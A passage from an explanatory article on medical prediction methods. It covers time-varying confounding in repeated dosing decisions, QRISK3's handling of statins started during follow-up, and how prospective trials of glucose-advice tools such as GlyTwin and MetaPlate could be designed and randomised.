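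These assumptions are harder to meet when treatment continues for months. A doctor may raise a dose because last month's glucose was high, and that glucose level depended partly on the earlier dose. Leaving glucose out of the model mixes up the drug's effect with the reason for prescribing it, but simply adding glucose can hide part of the earlier dose's effect. Researchers need methods that handle each decision in order, and records of what the doctor knew at the time.

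Treatment that people start during follow-up can also make predictions misleading. QRISK3, which UK doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, predicts cardiovascular disease over ten years. Its developers did not account for statins that people started during those years. Someone may therefore appear to be at low risk because similar people later took the statins that the doctor is considering not prescribing.

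### What a prospective test would measure

The GlyTwin team plans to have clinicians review suggestions for recorded data, then have a small group of patients follow the advice under supervision. A larger study would compare a period without the advice to a period with it. It would measure how long glucose stays in range, how often it goes too high or too low, how much it rises after meals, and what participants think of the app. MetaPlate's planned trial has the same before-and-after design, with four weeks for each period.

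This design can't separate the effect of the advice from other changes over those weeks. People might eat more carefully as they get used to watching their glucose, for example. Randomly choosing who gets the advice first would largely solve this problem, because the others would show what happens without it.

Such a trial should record which suggestions people followed and compare their predicted glucose with the levels measured afterwards. The main result should cover everyone who was offered the advice, including those who dropped out. The trial should also give one group simple advice, such as to eat less carbohydrate, to find out whether the counterfactuals add anything.
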